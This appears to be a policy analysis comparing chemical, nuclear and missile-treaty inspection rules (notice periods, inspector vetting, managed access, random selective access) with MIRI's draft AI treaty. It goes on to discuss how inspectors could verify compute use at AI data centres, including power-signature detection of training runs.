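The Additional Protocol gives a state three months to reject an inspector after the IAEA's board has approved that person. States can also withdraw their acceptance later under their basic agreements with the agency. Iran did this in September 2023 for about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. The agency protested but conceded that the rules formally permitted it.

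In the MIRI drafts, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspection team. The inspecting body helps them maintain lists of approved inspectors, so much of the vetting would presumably happen in advance. Neither *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website nor the November version sets a deadline for objections or stops a state from withdrawing its approval after the Council has ordered an inspection. A state that must admit inspectors within 24 hours could spend that time rejecting them. Adding a one-sentence ban on last-minute removals, like the CWC's, would fix this.

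Unlike the CWC, the drafts do not bar the accuser's own nationals from the inspection team. If China requested an inspection in the United States, Chinese engineers could join the team with US approval. The United States would probably refuse, but a smaller country under pressure might find it harder to do so. The November draft gives the host country this right of approval only for challenge inspections. When American and Chinese inspectors approve larger training runs in person, the draft does not let the host country reject individual inspectors.

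Objections to individual inspectors could do more damage in AI than in chemistry because qualified people are scarcer. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that recruited such engineers would be hiring from rivals of the companies it inspects. Governments would then have good reasons to object to many candidates, and there would be few others to choose from.

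### How much warning the host gets

The notice periods look similar until one checks when each clock starts.

| Regime | Notice to the inspected state | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|
| CWC, undeclared site | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
| CWC, most declared sites | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Within about 27 hours of the team's arrival in the country |
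| Additional Protocol, usual rule | At least 24 hours | After the notice period |
| Additional Protocol, on a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting | At least 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances | After the notice period |
| Both MIRI drafts | No minimum | Within 24 hours of the order |

The IAEA gives the host at least 24 hours to prepare, whereas MIRI's draft gives it at most 24, and the Council could ask for entry sooner. Under the CWC, 120 hours may pass between the first notice and inspectors' entry to an undeclared site, and the two sides can spend up to 72 of those hours bargaining over the site's boundary. The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

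Hosts need time to protect secrets by briefing escorts, locking away unrelated papers and deciding which rooms are sensitive. A cheat can use the same hours to destroy evidence, though some evidence is harder to remove than others. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect years later. A company can delete training logs and checkpoints in minutes, and needs only a network connection to move a copy abroad. Removing thousands of chips and their cooling equipment would take much longer. A day's notice is reasonable for an inspection meant to count hardware, but far too long for one that depends on finding files. Neither MIRI draft distinguishes between these two kinds of inspection.

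The drafts do provide for surveillance of the site during the 24 hours, and officials may search any person or vehicle that leaves. CWC inspectors can also check departing vehicles, subject to the host's right to shield secrets, but they cannot search staff or their private cars. MIRI has a practical reason to go further, because a drive holding a model's weights fits in a pocket. But the phones and laptops that engineers carry home also hold many secrets unrelated to the treaty. The November draft describes the searchers only as "officials from a Party", and the rule that both sides must approve inspectors does not cover them, so the people with the best opportunity to copy an engineer's laptop would be the least vetted.

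### How often states use these powers

No state has ever requested a CWC challenge inspection, although the right has existed since 1997. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections in that time. Some American officials and analysts warned years ago that the right to request a challenge inspection would lose its credibility and any deterrent effect if no state used it.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) examines the American-led air strikes of 14 April 2018, which followed a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma a week earlier. It questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The coalition's three governments suspected Syria strongly enough to bomb it, but they did not use a procedure that Syria's allies could hardly have blocked.

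Andersson Sundén and colleagues say challenge inspections go unused for political reasons, since states do not request them when the violator has a great power as its patron. The voting rule cannot be the main explanation, because Russia would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection of Syria. But a patron can still retaliate, and it can use its Security Council veto to prevent any punishment. An accuser also risks exposing its sources, and if the inspectors find nothing because the suspect has cleaned up, the suspect can claim that the inspection cleared it. These reasons would apply equally to AI. MIRI's drafts would also require the accuser to win a vote, so they would probably lead to even fewer inspections than the CWC unless fear of superintelligence made governments much bolder.

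The IAEA uses its powers regularly. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Complementary accesses are only part of that total, which also includes routine inspections. According to the IAEA (2025), 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025.

The IAEA's most contentious recent visits were to three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020. The agency's Director General reported that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three, and that the agency had been seeking an explanation since. Iran kept inspectors out of two of the locations for months, despite the 24-hour rule, and let them in only after the agency's board called on it to cooperate. Iran had been applying the protocol provisionally but stopped on 23 February 2021 (IAEA 2025).

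The Iranian case shows that a notice period means little if the host refuses entry. It also shows the value of letting technical staff decide, since the agency could act on an inconsistency without waiting for a government to make an accusation. Both MIRI drafts, by contrast, require the Council's approval to inspect an undeclared site, even when the inspecting body's analysts have strong evidence of a hidden cluster.

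### The Uppsala data and automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose taking the decision away from governments. During a two-day workshop in April 2026, they analysed a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

They found that treaties between two states use the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states use inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for two-state treaties. They suggest this is because two governments can manage mutual inspections but hundreds cannot easily coordinate them, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. By this measure, the September draft resembles a typical multilateral treaty. The November draft is unusual because it aims for worldwide membership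 but relies on the inspectors of two states.

The database also contains ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and seven bans on hiding things from them, all in treaties between two states. Both MIRI drafts put such promises into a multilateral text, a step that Andersson Sundén and colleagues would consider new and helpful. But Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which is also multilateral, so the database may be incomplete or define these clauses narrowly.

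Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want a new AI inspectorate to rely mainly on a monitoring network that would gather data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, as well as any information companies volunteered. Inspectors would go on site to follow up anomalies, respond to requests from states and make routine visits to the most important facilities. The researchers suggest replacing challenge inspections, which depend on an accusation, with "automatic compute-anomaly triggers", under which inspectors would visit if the data crossed a threshold fixed in advance.

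In the Texan example, a sudden rise in electricity use at an unregistered building could trigger an inspection without an accusation from China or a vote by the United States. Because neither government would start the process, neither would lose face or be able to choose a target because it housed a competitor of interest. China would also not have to disclose what its satellites had seen.

The statistics provide little support for automatic triggers because they describe how negotiators designed past treaties, not how well the designs worked. The argument for automatic triggers rests instead on the history of challenge inspections going unused. Electricity data alone also cannot distinguish a medical model from a cyberweapon, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the same chips can train either.

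False alarms could be common. Suppose a country has 1,000 monitored clusters, a program checks each one every week, and one check in 1,000 wrongly reports a violation. That would lead to about 52 unnecessary inspections a year, well above MIRI's cap of 20, and each would put an innocent company's secrets at risk. Raising the threshold for reporting a violation would reduce false alarms but make cheating easier to hide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the threshold to future work.

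An automatic trigger is also hard to reconcile with the Additional Protocol's ban on mechanistic verification, which spares companies from inspections made without a particular reason. As a compromise, an anomaly could automatically open an inquiry, and technical staff could decide whether to send a team after giving the operator a short time to explain. This would resemble the IAEA's procedure for inconsistencies. It would spare most innocent companies a visit without giving accused governments a veto.

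## Managed access in chemical and nuclear inspections

Once inspectors are on their way, the inspected state's main protection is managed access, which lets it shield unrelated secrets. The CWC and the Additional Protocol both provide for it, but the CWC does so in much more detail. Part X of its verification annex sets deadlines, distances and examples of what the inspected state may cover up. Part X is as binding as the convention's main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The Additional Protocol has one short article on managed access and leaves the details to the IAEA and each state.

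### Reaching the site under the CWC

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state that requests a challenge inspection draws a "requested perimeter" around the place it suspects. This line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can accept it or propose an "alternative perimeter". The alternative must enclose the entire requested area, so the inspected state can enlarge the site but not exclude a building. The line that is finally applied is called the "final perimeter".

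A host may have an honest reason to enlarge the site, because moving the perimeter outwards keeps inspectors further from a sensitive building while they wait to enter. During the wait, inspectors can use instruments and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

If the two sides cannot agree on a perimeter within 24 hours, the host must take the team to the host's alternative perimeter, where they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours. If they still disagree, the alternative perimeter becomes final. The host must still give access inside the requested perimeter, so a dispute over the boundary can delay the inspection but not prevent it.

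The table counts the main time limits for an undeclared site from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival, or earlier | The host has learned which site the team will inspect |
| 12 | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
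| 36 | The team has reached the perimeter |
| 108 | The team has entered the site |
| 192 | The inspection has ended, if entry took the full 108 hours and the host has not agreed to an extension |

The last figure comes from adding the 84 hours that an inspection may last. Those hours run continuously, through nights and weekends.

When inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over monitoring the exits. They can log, photograph and film departing traffic and check goods vehicles. If the host shields part of a load, it must try to show that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. Before the inspectors enter, the host briefs them, gives them a scale map and can point out sensitive equipment, documents or areas. The inspectors then write a plan listing the areas they want to see.

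*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a Washington workshop where 28 specialists from eight countries worked through a hypothetical case. The United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex with about 50 structures. Four inspectors land at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday. Officials keep them near the airport until the other 26 arrive and the host has examined all the equipment. The team reaches the site after 33 hours and enters at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 108 hours after the first inspectors landed.

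The US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as the host's absolute right, although Tucker notes that others disputed this. The treaty's wording favours the critics, because the host must provide access "as soon as possible" and 108 hours is only the outer limit. But inspectors have no way to enforce "as soon as possible" if the host chooses to delay.

### What the host may shield

Inside the site, the two sides negotiate access to each place. Part X gives examples of what the host may do to protect confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons:

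- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computers and turn off devices that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
- ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms in a sensitive building, instead of visiting all of them
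- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Tucker illustrates the last measure with a pilot plant, a small installation where a company tests a new process. Most of the team might wait at the door while one inspector walks through and checks for weapons. Fewer people then see the process, and a company may find it easier to accept a single visitor whose background it knows.

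A host that uses these rights must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has shielded is not being used for the suspected violation. It could lift part of a cover, for instance, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. More generally, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the question. A company that had covered a new reactor vessel might let inspectors see the pipes leading into it and take a wipe sample from the floor underneath. Neither MIRI draft has such a rule.

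The host must also allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches. It can take measures to protect national security, but cannot use any of these exceptions to hide a violation. The word "effort" is the weak point, because a host could make several reasonable but inconclusive offers and claim to have done its duty.

Inspectors must also start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and go further only when necessary. They may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and they must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

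Limits on sample analysis can greatly reduce what inspectors learn. Tucker describes software that "blinds" the analysis by hiding some of the results, with five levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, the chemist sees only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, the convention's most tightly controlled list. The chemist cannot tell which chemical it is, how well it matches the reference data, or even whether the machine is working. A new nerve agent that is on none of the lists would not show up. The workshop's report recommends that inspectors instead offer to do the full analysis in front of the host's representatives. That would give the inspectors a more reliable result, but the people in the room would learn more about the company's chemistry.

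Inspectors also have few chances to repeat a failed test. The OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site per inspection.

### Random selective access

Visiting a sample of buildings, a technique known as random selective access, is the one shielding measure whose effect on detection is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of buildings on the site, g the number that contain evidence of a violation, and n the number that inspectors visit. If they choose at random, the probability of visiting at least one guilty building is

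P = 1 − C(N − g, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that miss every guilty building.

If inspectors may visit 10 of a site's 40 buildings and one building contains a violation, the formula reduces to n/N, or 10/40, so they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If four buildings contain violations, the probability that all four are among the 30 unvisited buildings is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 0.30, which leaves a chance of about 70 per cent of finding at least one.

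Sampling therefore works much better against a large programme than a small one. If four of the 40 buildings were used for banned work, inspectors would need to visit 17 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one were used this way, they would need to visit 36, which would leave the host protecting just four.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation when they see one. If they recognised it only 80 per cent of the time, their chance of finding a violation confined to one building would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nobody moves the evidence after hearing which buildings the inspectors have chosen. Inspectors can reduce this risk by announcing their choices late and posting people outside the buildings they plan to enter.

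However, despite the technique's name, inspectors do not have to choose at random, because Part X lets them select buildings "of their choice". If good intelligence allowed them to rule out half the site, they could pick their 10 buildings from the remaining 20 and double their chance of finding the building where the violation is to 50 per cent.

The workshop's fictional host used random selection in a questionable way. It let inspectors enter five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen by room number. If only one room held evidence of a violation, the inspectors had only a one-in-three chance of finding it, even if they recognised everything they saw. The five rooms were empty apart from fume hoods. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area, but the host refused access because the random selection had not included it.

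Tucker reports that some participants thought random selection was inappropriate for choosing rooms in the laboratory. Random selection works best when buildings look the same from outside and have the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several participants would have let the team walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms to inspect closely. This would have exposed a little of every room, but it would also have let the inspectors choose any that looked suspicious.

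### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

Under Article 7 of the protocol's model text (reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), a state can request managed access to stop the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", to meet requirements for safety or physical protection (the guards, locks and barriers that prevent theft and sabotage), or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. If the state asks, the IAEA must agree arrangements with it.

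The first ground has no equivalent in the CWC's list of shielding measures, which covers only information unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the protocol, a state can shield the design of a uranium centrifuge even though centrifuges are the subject of the inspection. An AI treaty would need a rule like the nuclear one, because the weights of a dangerous model may be both evidence of a violation and dangerous to spread.

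The CWC explicitly lets the host take measures to protect national security, which Article 7 does not list as a separate ground. A state with an unrelated military secret at a nuclear site would have to base its request on one of Article 7's three grounds, most plausibly physical protection.

Article 7 also lets a state identify places where it may want managed access when it submits its declarations to the IAEA. This gives both sides time to work out a procedure before inspectors arrive. It also reveals where the sensitive rooms are, which may be why the advance notice is optional. Under the CWC, the host of a challenge inspection can point out sensitive areas at the briefing, shortly before the team enters.

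Managed access arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what it needs to do to provide "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, or to resolve any specific question or inconsistency that led to the visit. For example, a state could cover a control panel unless the agency needed to read it to settle the question.

The protocol protects some secrets without managed access, by limiting what inspectors can do at each type of location. At a factory that makes centrifuge parts, they can look around, take environmental samples (such as dust or soil), use radiation detectors and examine the relevant production and shipping records. At a location that the state has never declared, they must begin with environmental samples, and can look around and use detectors only if the samples do not resolve the matter. A company with no nuclear material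 might therefore only have to let inspectors take a few swabs.

States and the IAEA can write more detailed rules in "subsidiary arrangements", and if either side asks for these, the two must agree on them within 90 days. Until they do, the agency can carry out its visits and the state can still use managed access, so neither side gains by delaying the negotiations. The same interim rule would suit the MIRI drafts, because their annexes are unwritten.

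### When the two sides disagree

Neither regime gives anyone the authority to decide on the spot whether a cover should come off. Under the CWC, the inspection team and the host negotiate. According to Tucker's report, a host can use a particular technique only if the team agrees. Part X is less clear, since it makes access a matter for negotiation but also gives the host "the right to take measures" to protect confidential information. In practice, the host controls access, and the team can only refuse to accept that what it was shown is an adequate answer.

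The team's leverage is its report, which must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave and whether this allowed the inspectors to do their job. A host that shields too much risks a report that leaves the question open. But the 84-hour limit favours the host, because a six-hour argument over one laboratory uses up about 7 per cent of the inspection, and the inspection can be extended only if the host agrees.

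The nuclear rule leaves more of the judgement to the inspecting body. The state and the IAEA must agree on the arrangements, but the agency decides whether it can give credible assurance afterwards. If it cannot, it can withhold that conclusion and keep asking. The state has no 84-hour limit to wait out, and inspectors return regularly to states with nuclear facilities. The IAEA's board can also call on the state to cooperate, as it did with Iran in 2020.

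The protocol has separate rules for a state that is unable to provide access at all. At a parts factory or an undeclared location, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay. For an undeclared location, this can include sampling at an adjacent location. The protocol allows no such substitute on a nuclear site, where the state must let inspectors in.

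The CWC is more precise about timing and methods, but the protocol sets a higher standard for the result. A host can meet its duty under the CWC by making a reasonable effort, even if the inspectors remain unsure. The protocol does not allow arrangements that prevent the IAEA from doing the necessary checks, however hard the state has tried.

### What trial inspections found

Much of the practical knowledge about managed access comes from practice inspections. Britain began holding them while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the CWC. In June 1989, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that a programme of trial inspections at military facilities would test challenge inspections in practice (Hansard, 1989). The programme took two years and consisted of six inspections at government-owned sites (Hansard, 1990). Its main aim was to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance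 while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites.

Britain presented its analysis to the other negotiators in July 1990, in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (UK Government, 1990). More trials followed before the treaty was finished. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists 1991 reports on two joint exercises with Germany and on practice inspections at civil chemical plants. Spain submitted a report on its own trial to the Conference on Disarmament in June 1992. Britain kept practising after the convention took effect, and Hansard (1999) mentions another simulated challenge inspection that June.

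John Walker, a British Foreign Office specialist, summarised the lessons of the British trials for the Washington workshop. The most important was that owners can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepare the site carefully. This is good evidence against refusing all access, because the British government was testing its own secret sites and had strong reason to watch for leaks. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a cheat, since "some form of access" may mean only a brief look from a doorway.

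Hosts also did better when they were open about everything that was not secret, because inspectors were then more willing to believe them about the rest. But when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors felt steered and became suspicious. Walker advised hosts not to guess when they did not know an answer. He advised inspectors to follow paper trails, to look for anomalies and ask the host to explain them, and not to let their equipment dominate the inspection.

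Some trials exposed problems that the treaty's drafters could hardly have solved in the text. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once during a shift change. Inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. Briefings at US military sites were among the worst, because the hosts tended to disclose as little as possible.

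A British exercise tested what happens when the requesting state's observer is a spy. The organisers gave the person playing the observer a list of secrets to collect. The host confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer called a press conference to accuse the host of hiding something. The confinement protected the host's secrets but weakened its case that it had nothing to hide. Part X would have allowed a milder response, since it entitles the observer only to the access the host grants.

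Tucker writes that Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial inspections by 2002, with teams of about ten people. A real inspection of a large site could need many more. The workshop's team of 30 had to split across four flights, which gave the host an excuse to keep the first arrivals waiting.

The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, although no state has requested one. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes an exercise in Slovakia in May 2025, in which 13 inspectors practised reconnaissance, sampling and keeping a secure record of who had handled each sample, with real chemical agents present. Another 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation, which may be just as useful when a host wants to restrict access.

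The update also lists practical gaps. By 31 May 2025, 51 member states had not designated the points of entry that inspection teams should use, although the 36-hour and 108-hour limits run from the team's arrival there. There was no record of approved radio frequencies for 107 states. Inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, which makes it hard to keep experienced people, but the organisation has been able to rehire former inspectors since late 2024.

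Britain and Norway rehearsed managed access in exercises held in Norway in 2008 and 2009 (UK Government, 2012). Inspectors visited the "Atomic Weapons Laboratory" of an invented country called Torland to follow the dismantling of an invented weapon. A source of radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the warhead, and the planners assembled the laboratory from generic features that any such site might have. This design let the two countries practise the procedure without exposing a real weapon. The exercises concerned disarmament, which is outside the Additional Protocol.

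### Time and cover for a cheat

Critics of managed access can point out that every protection for an honest host, starting with time to prepare, also helps a dishonest one. The host of a CWC challenge inspection learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands and need not start recording departures until 12 hours after the landing, so for at least a full day nobody has to record what leaves the site. For up to 24 hours more, the host's own record may be the only one, a procedure that Tucker says the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility". Inspectors then watch the gates, but staff can still carry documents out in their pockets or private cars.

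Enlarging a site's perimeter creates more places to hide things. If a site grows from 40 buildings to 60 and inspectors may still visit only 10, their chance of finding the one building that contains a violation falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. They could insist on visiting a quarter of the buildings, but this would take longer, and the inspection would still be limited to 84 hours. Once inspectors are inside, the host can cover equipment, restrict sample analysis and claim commercial secrecy, as an innocent company would.

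The end of the workshop's scenario shows how these advantages combine. The host sent almost all the workers home, supposedly to make the inspection easier, so hardly anyone was available to answer questions. It refused to let the team sample some drums that appeared to contain chemical waste and offered treated waste water instead, on condition that the analysis was blinded. The inspectors got some access to every structure and found no listed chemicals, but they left with unanswered questions. The host then claimed that the inspection had proved its innocence and demanded compensation.

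Defenders of managed access argue that a chemical weapons programme needs bulky equipment and supplies, which are hard to take away in a private car. The programme can also leave traces in soil and waste water and on surfaces, and inspectors may sample around the perimeter while they wait to enter. A cheat also has to make purchase orders, overtime sheets and production logs agree with its cover story, perhaps in only a few days. Tucker concedes in his introduction that inspectors are unlikely to find a filled munition, but argues that they may find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggests a violation.

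Shielding can also reveal cheating, because inspectors become suspicious when a host asks for more protection than the site seems to need. Their report will also record what the host refused to show. But this deters only hosts that care about the report, and a government hiding a weapons programme may prefer a critical report to being discovered.

Managed access is also worthwhile for a political reason, even if inspectors catch only some cheats. Without it, states with secrets to protect would probably refuse challenge inspections altogether.

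These answers are persuasive for a factory that has produced tonnes of a nerve agent, but much less so for a small laboratory where the main evidence is paperwork and a few flasks. Even the audit of records was limited, because at the time of the workshop the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing, and a host could restrict access to its computer files.

Some delays give a cheating host an advantage but protect very few secrets. Tucker's report recommends sending a small advance team, with one person for each entrance and one to spare, to start watching the exits while the other inspectors travel. People standing outside a gate learn little about what is inside. But the CWC lets the host keep the advance team at the airport until all the inspectors have arrived, and checking the equipment there can take another four to six hours. A new treaty could require the host to take the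 advance team to the site immediately, while still giving the host several days to prepare the rooms inside.

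## Managed access at an AI data centre

A host can cover the computers in a chemical plant without hiding much of the evidence, because most of it is in pipes, drums and soil. In an AI data centre, inspectors are there to check the computers themselves, so how much the host can shield depends on what the inspectors need to know. They can count the chips in a hall without seeing the screens, but they can learn very little from the outside of a rack about whether those chips are training a banned model.

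### Which chemical shielding measures carry over

Some of the measures in the CWC's Part X would work almost unchanged. A host could remove sensitive papers from offices, and perhaps wipe whiteboards under the same rule. It would not be allowed to remove records of the suspected activity, such as the log of a training run. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare production records with stocks and deliveries, but a log may be the only trace of a finished training run. An AI treaty would therefore need to list the records that operators must keep and show to inspectors.

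Covering equipment also works if the inspectors only want to count or identify it. A host could hang a sheet over a rack of servers and leave gaps for the serial numbers, which inspectors would compare with the register of chips. The network cables would have to stay visible, because the wiring shows how many chips can work together on one computation. The sheet could hide everything else, such as a proprietary cooling system or a label with a customer's name.

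The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to log off its computers during an inspection, but of the convention's managed-access measures, this one transfers worst to an AI data centre. Inspectors would see the machines running without knowing what they were computing. Shutting the machines down would be worse, because chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off. A treaty could let the host log off office computers but require it to keep one screen on, showing current jobs, their starting times and the number of chips each one uses. The host could hide the name and purpose of each job. Inspectors would still need a separate measurement to compare with the list, because a cheating host could edit it.

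The CWC also lets a host limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance. The equivalent at a data centre would be a test that showed inspectors only whether a job was banned training. Such a test is hard to design because training a model and using it involve the same chips and much of the same arithmetic.

Random selection could work better than it does at a chemical site, because a large training run occupies many chips at once. If a run uses 1,000 of a site's 5,000 chips and inspectors examine 10 at random, they have about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of missing it. With 20 chips, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. This calculation holds only if inspectors can tell what a chip is doing and the host cannot move the run after hearing which chips they have picked. Software can move a run in minutes, so the host would have to record the state of every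 chip before the inspectors announced their choice.

Letting only one inspector into a sensitive room protects the host less if that inspector is an AI expert, because a single engineer who understands a training method can pass it on.

### What Articles V and VII provide

Article V of the November 2025 MIRI draft covers the location of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered chip cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A state must normally announce each transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the CTB's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction.

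If states followed the article's advice to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, inspectors would have no reason to walk past the servers that hold a ministry's e-mail. Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. Armed forces may still object, because a separate hall of AI chips is easier for an enemy to find and destroy. MIRI counts this as an advantage, because other states could disable the chips of a government that broke the agreement.

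The cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic in Article VII are meant for "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage", but the CWC's shielding measures suit visits of a few days. A host can cover a rack for 84 hours, whereas a permanent camera needs a fixed view that excludes secrets from the start. Cameras aimed at doors and the fronts of racks could keep engineers' screens out of view and still show whether anyone removed chips. The draft does not specify where the cameras should point or who may watch the footage.

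The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, according to MIRI's commentary. Such instruments help cover the gaps between inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. MIRI would fill some of the gaps with resident inspectors, and cites the two that the US nuclear regulator stations at each commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the US government at US plants, so they are a weak precedent for foreign inspectors.

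The CTB may also limit how fast chips exchange data, how fast they calculate or how precise their arithmetic is, so that banned training becomes impractical while other uses continue. The draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. An army is unlikely to accept this on computers it would need in a war, especially if a rival helped to control the switch.

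If the CTB concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must power the hardware off. Inspectors or approved instruments must then confirm that it stays off.

Article VII allows lighter physical access at sensitive facilities to make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for treating sites differently. A data centre that once trained leading models could contribute more to a banned run than most others, so it may need closer monitoring. The commentary's footnote on verifiers' access says methods should be "narrowly scoped when possible", but it does not specify who decides what is possible.

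### What the draft lacks

The November draft lacks the detailed procedures that Part X of the CWC's annex builds on similar principles. It lets officials watch a suspected site and search people and vehicles that leave, but it neither requires anyone to define the site's boundary nor gives a method for doing so. If a data hall stands inside a military base, a boundary around the whole base would expose every barracks and command post to searches. A boundary drawn tightly around the hall might leave out its electrical substation and the points where its fibre-optic cables enter, which are good places for instruments. A better procedure would let the host exclude the rest of the base but not the hall's power and network connections.

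The draft also doesn't list what a host may cover, remove or switch off. So an honest operator cannot tell in advance what it may protect, and inspectors have no standard for judging whether a refusal is excessive.

The most serious omission is Part X's requirement that the host offer other evidence in place of whatever it withholds. The power-off rule partly substitutes for this requirement. As written, it is stronger, because an operator that fails to convince the CTB loses the use of its chips, while a host that fails to convince the OPCW's inspectors gets only a critical report. But the United States and China, the two members of the Executive Council, can each veto the CTB's decisions, so either could keep its own clusters running.

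### Watching the gates of a missile plant

MIRI's commentary also cites a precedent for monitoring a secret site without entering it. The 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, known as the INF Treaty, allowed a yearly quota of short-notice inspections and also let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans monitored a plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and the Soviets monitored one at Magna, Utah. Up to 30 inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence day and night, for as long as 13 years, but could not go inside. According to the Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, the Soviet team in Utah checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile.

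The treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reproduces, protected secrets by using size and weight to limit which vehicles inspectors could search. Each plant had one main gate and at most two other exits, which sensors monitored. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that left, including railway wagons. If it was too small or too light to carry a banned missile or its longest stage, they had to let it go. If it was large enough but supposedly carried no missile, they could look for containers or covered objects big enough to hold one, and the host had to show that these did not.

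The plants could still make permitted missiles, some of which partly resembled banned ones. Inspectors could measure the closed canisters of these missiles and image the contents without damaging them. They could look inside a canister only eight times a year, with an escort present.

When INF inspectors entered other sites, they could not take photographs themselves. The host's escorts took them on request, using an instant camera that made duplicate prints, one for each side. An AI treaty could copy this rule so that the host would know exactly which images had left the building.

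Gate monitoring suits missiles because they are large and have to leave the factory to be used. Chips are used inside the data centre, and the finished model is a file that can leave through a cable. Inspectors at the gates could stop a truckload of undeclared chips from leaving, which would help keep the register accurate, but they would learn nothing about the computations inside. They would have to measure the electricity, heat and data passing in and out to learn about those from outside.

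### What instruments can show from outside

Total power use gives a rough idea of a site's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), and that outsiders can still detect most facilities of this size. Their large cooling plants are visible in satellite images, whereas a site with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. Total power use cannot show whether a site runs AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw a large, steady load. Heat measurements mostly provide the same information, but they can reveal a generator that the electricity meter does not cover.

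Rapid power readings reveal much more, including the rhythm of a large training run. In such a run, thousands of chips calculate at full power, slow down to exchange results and start again, about once a second. Their power use drops by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange, so the whole site's consumption rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that finds this rhythm. The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each possible rhythm in every frame and finds the most plausible sequence of rhythms across the frames. It can therefore follow a run whose pace drifts, for example because some chips overheat.

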